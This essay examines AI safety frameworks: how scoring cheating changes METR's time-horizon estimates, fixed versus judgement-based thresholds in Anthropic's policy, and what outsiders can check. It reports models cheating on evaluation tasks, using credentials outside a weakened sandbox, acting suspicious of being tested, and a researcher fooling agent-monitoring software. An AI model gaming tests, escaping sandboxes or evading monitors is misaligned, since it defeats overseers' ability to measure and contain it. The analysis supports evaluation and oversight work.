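A cutoff means little until the evaluator has decided what counts as a success. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

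Counting those attempts as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest, which is at least 24 times larger. If a framework required escalation at 40 hours, a working week, the same attempts would trigger it under two of the scoring rules but not the third. A larger sample wouldn't resolve this, because the rules differ in what they count.

The scoring of cheating also affects how often the alarm goes off with the suite of 50 tasks. Suppose a model succeeds honestly on 10% of the tasks in the population and passes another 10% by cheating. If the developer counts cheating as failure, the alarm goes off 2.45% of the time. If it counts cheating as success, the alarm goes off 56% of the time. If it drops those attempts, about 45 remain and the alarm goes off roughly 5% of the time.

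Each scoring rule can be reasonable. A model that reads the answer from a badly protected file hasn't shown that it can do the task, so an evaluator interested in research ability might count the attempt as a failure. In a test of cyber capability, breaking into the grading software may be the skill being tested. The evaluator can also report all three figures, as long as the developer has decided beforehand which one its rule uses. Otherwise, a developer that has seen 11.3 and 270 could pick the figure that gives the verdict it wants.

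### Judgement or a fixed rule

In February 2026, Anthropic's framework moved from fixed triggers to more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the earlier version as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. That trigger was less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

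One argument for using judgement is that fixed tests become less informative as models improve. When a model passes nearly every task in a suite, the suite can no longer measure how far its ability extends, and every new model will trigger a cutoff chosen a year earlier. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded with a simple rule to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, regardless of the result of the subjective assessment.

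Evidence can also conflict. In the test of Mythos 5.2 that thezvi quotes, teams of experts used the model to plan biological research. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario thought it would have been impossible to finish in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A mechanical rule would have to weigh these results, and nobody has data on how well any weighting predicts real danger. The prior probability of danger is just as uncertain, so the expected-cost rule can't resolve the conflict either.

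Developers can also act when no rule requires it. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January to strengthen its security and alignment work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

These are good reasons not to let one benchmark score decide everything, but weaker reasons for leaving the decision open until the results arrive. Thezvi calls Anthropic's threshold assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered CB-2. Anthropic could answer that before a test even if the evidence is mixed. For instance, it could state that a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 from any team would trigger a second panel. Choosing 6 would be a judgement, but Anthropic would make that judgement before knowing whether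 it would delay a release.

That matters because a developer gains from one of the two answers. Even honest reviewers who want to release a model can find a weakness that keeps it below a threshold, and those who want to stop it can find a success that worries them. In the decisions about Opus 4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, judgement went against the companies' immediate commercial interest, so a biased reading of the evidence is a less likely explanation. The Mythos 5 decision was the only one where judgement kept a model below a threshold, so it needed the clearest criterion in advance.

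A fixed rule can fail because the company abandons it when it becomes expensive. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This argument concerns large commitments such as halting development. It is much weaker against a rule that triggers another month of testing, which a company can afford to follow.

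### What outsiders can check

Reproducing a safety claim can mean recalculating it from the developer's data, running the same test again or repeating the study with new tasks. Frameworks and system cards seldom give outsiders enough information to do even the first. For that, outsiders would need the result for each task, the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the cutoff and evidence of when the developer set it. Developers have a legitimate reason to keep dangerous tasks secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the cutoff or the error rates.

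So far, the main substitute has been showing confidential material to a reviewer. For its review of a 2025 pilot report, METR received unredacted documents, including the internal evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 hadn't passed the next autonomy threshold (METR, 2025). A METR researcher later spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and was able to disable or fool it with modest effort.

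These reviews do find problems. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic relied on. It also objects that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. The figure of 1.97 came from a review of the same kind, and readers could not have calculated it from the public report. They now have to trust METR as well as Anthropic, though METR has less to gain from a particular answer.

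Publishing sample sizes helps readers judge whether differences between models are due to chance, even if the tasks stay secret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. If each model faced about 1,800 independent scenarios, the standard error of the difference between the first two is about 0.6 percentage points, so their 0.2-point gap could easily be chance. The improvement on Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance. Readers still can't tell how much of that improvement would hold outside the test, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated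 more often than any other recent Claude model did.
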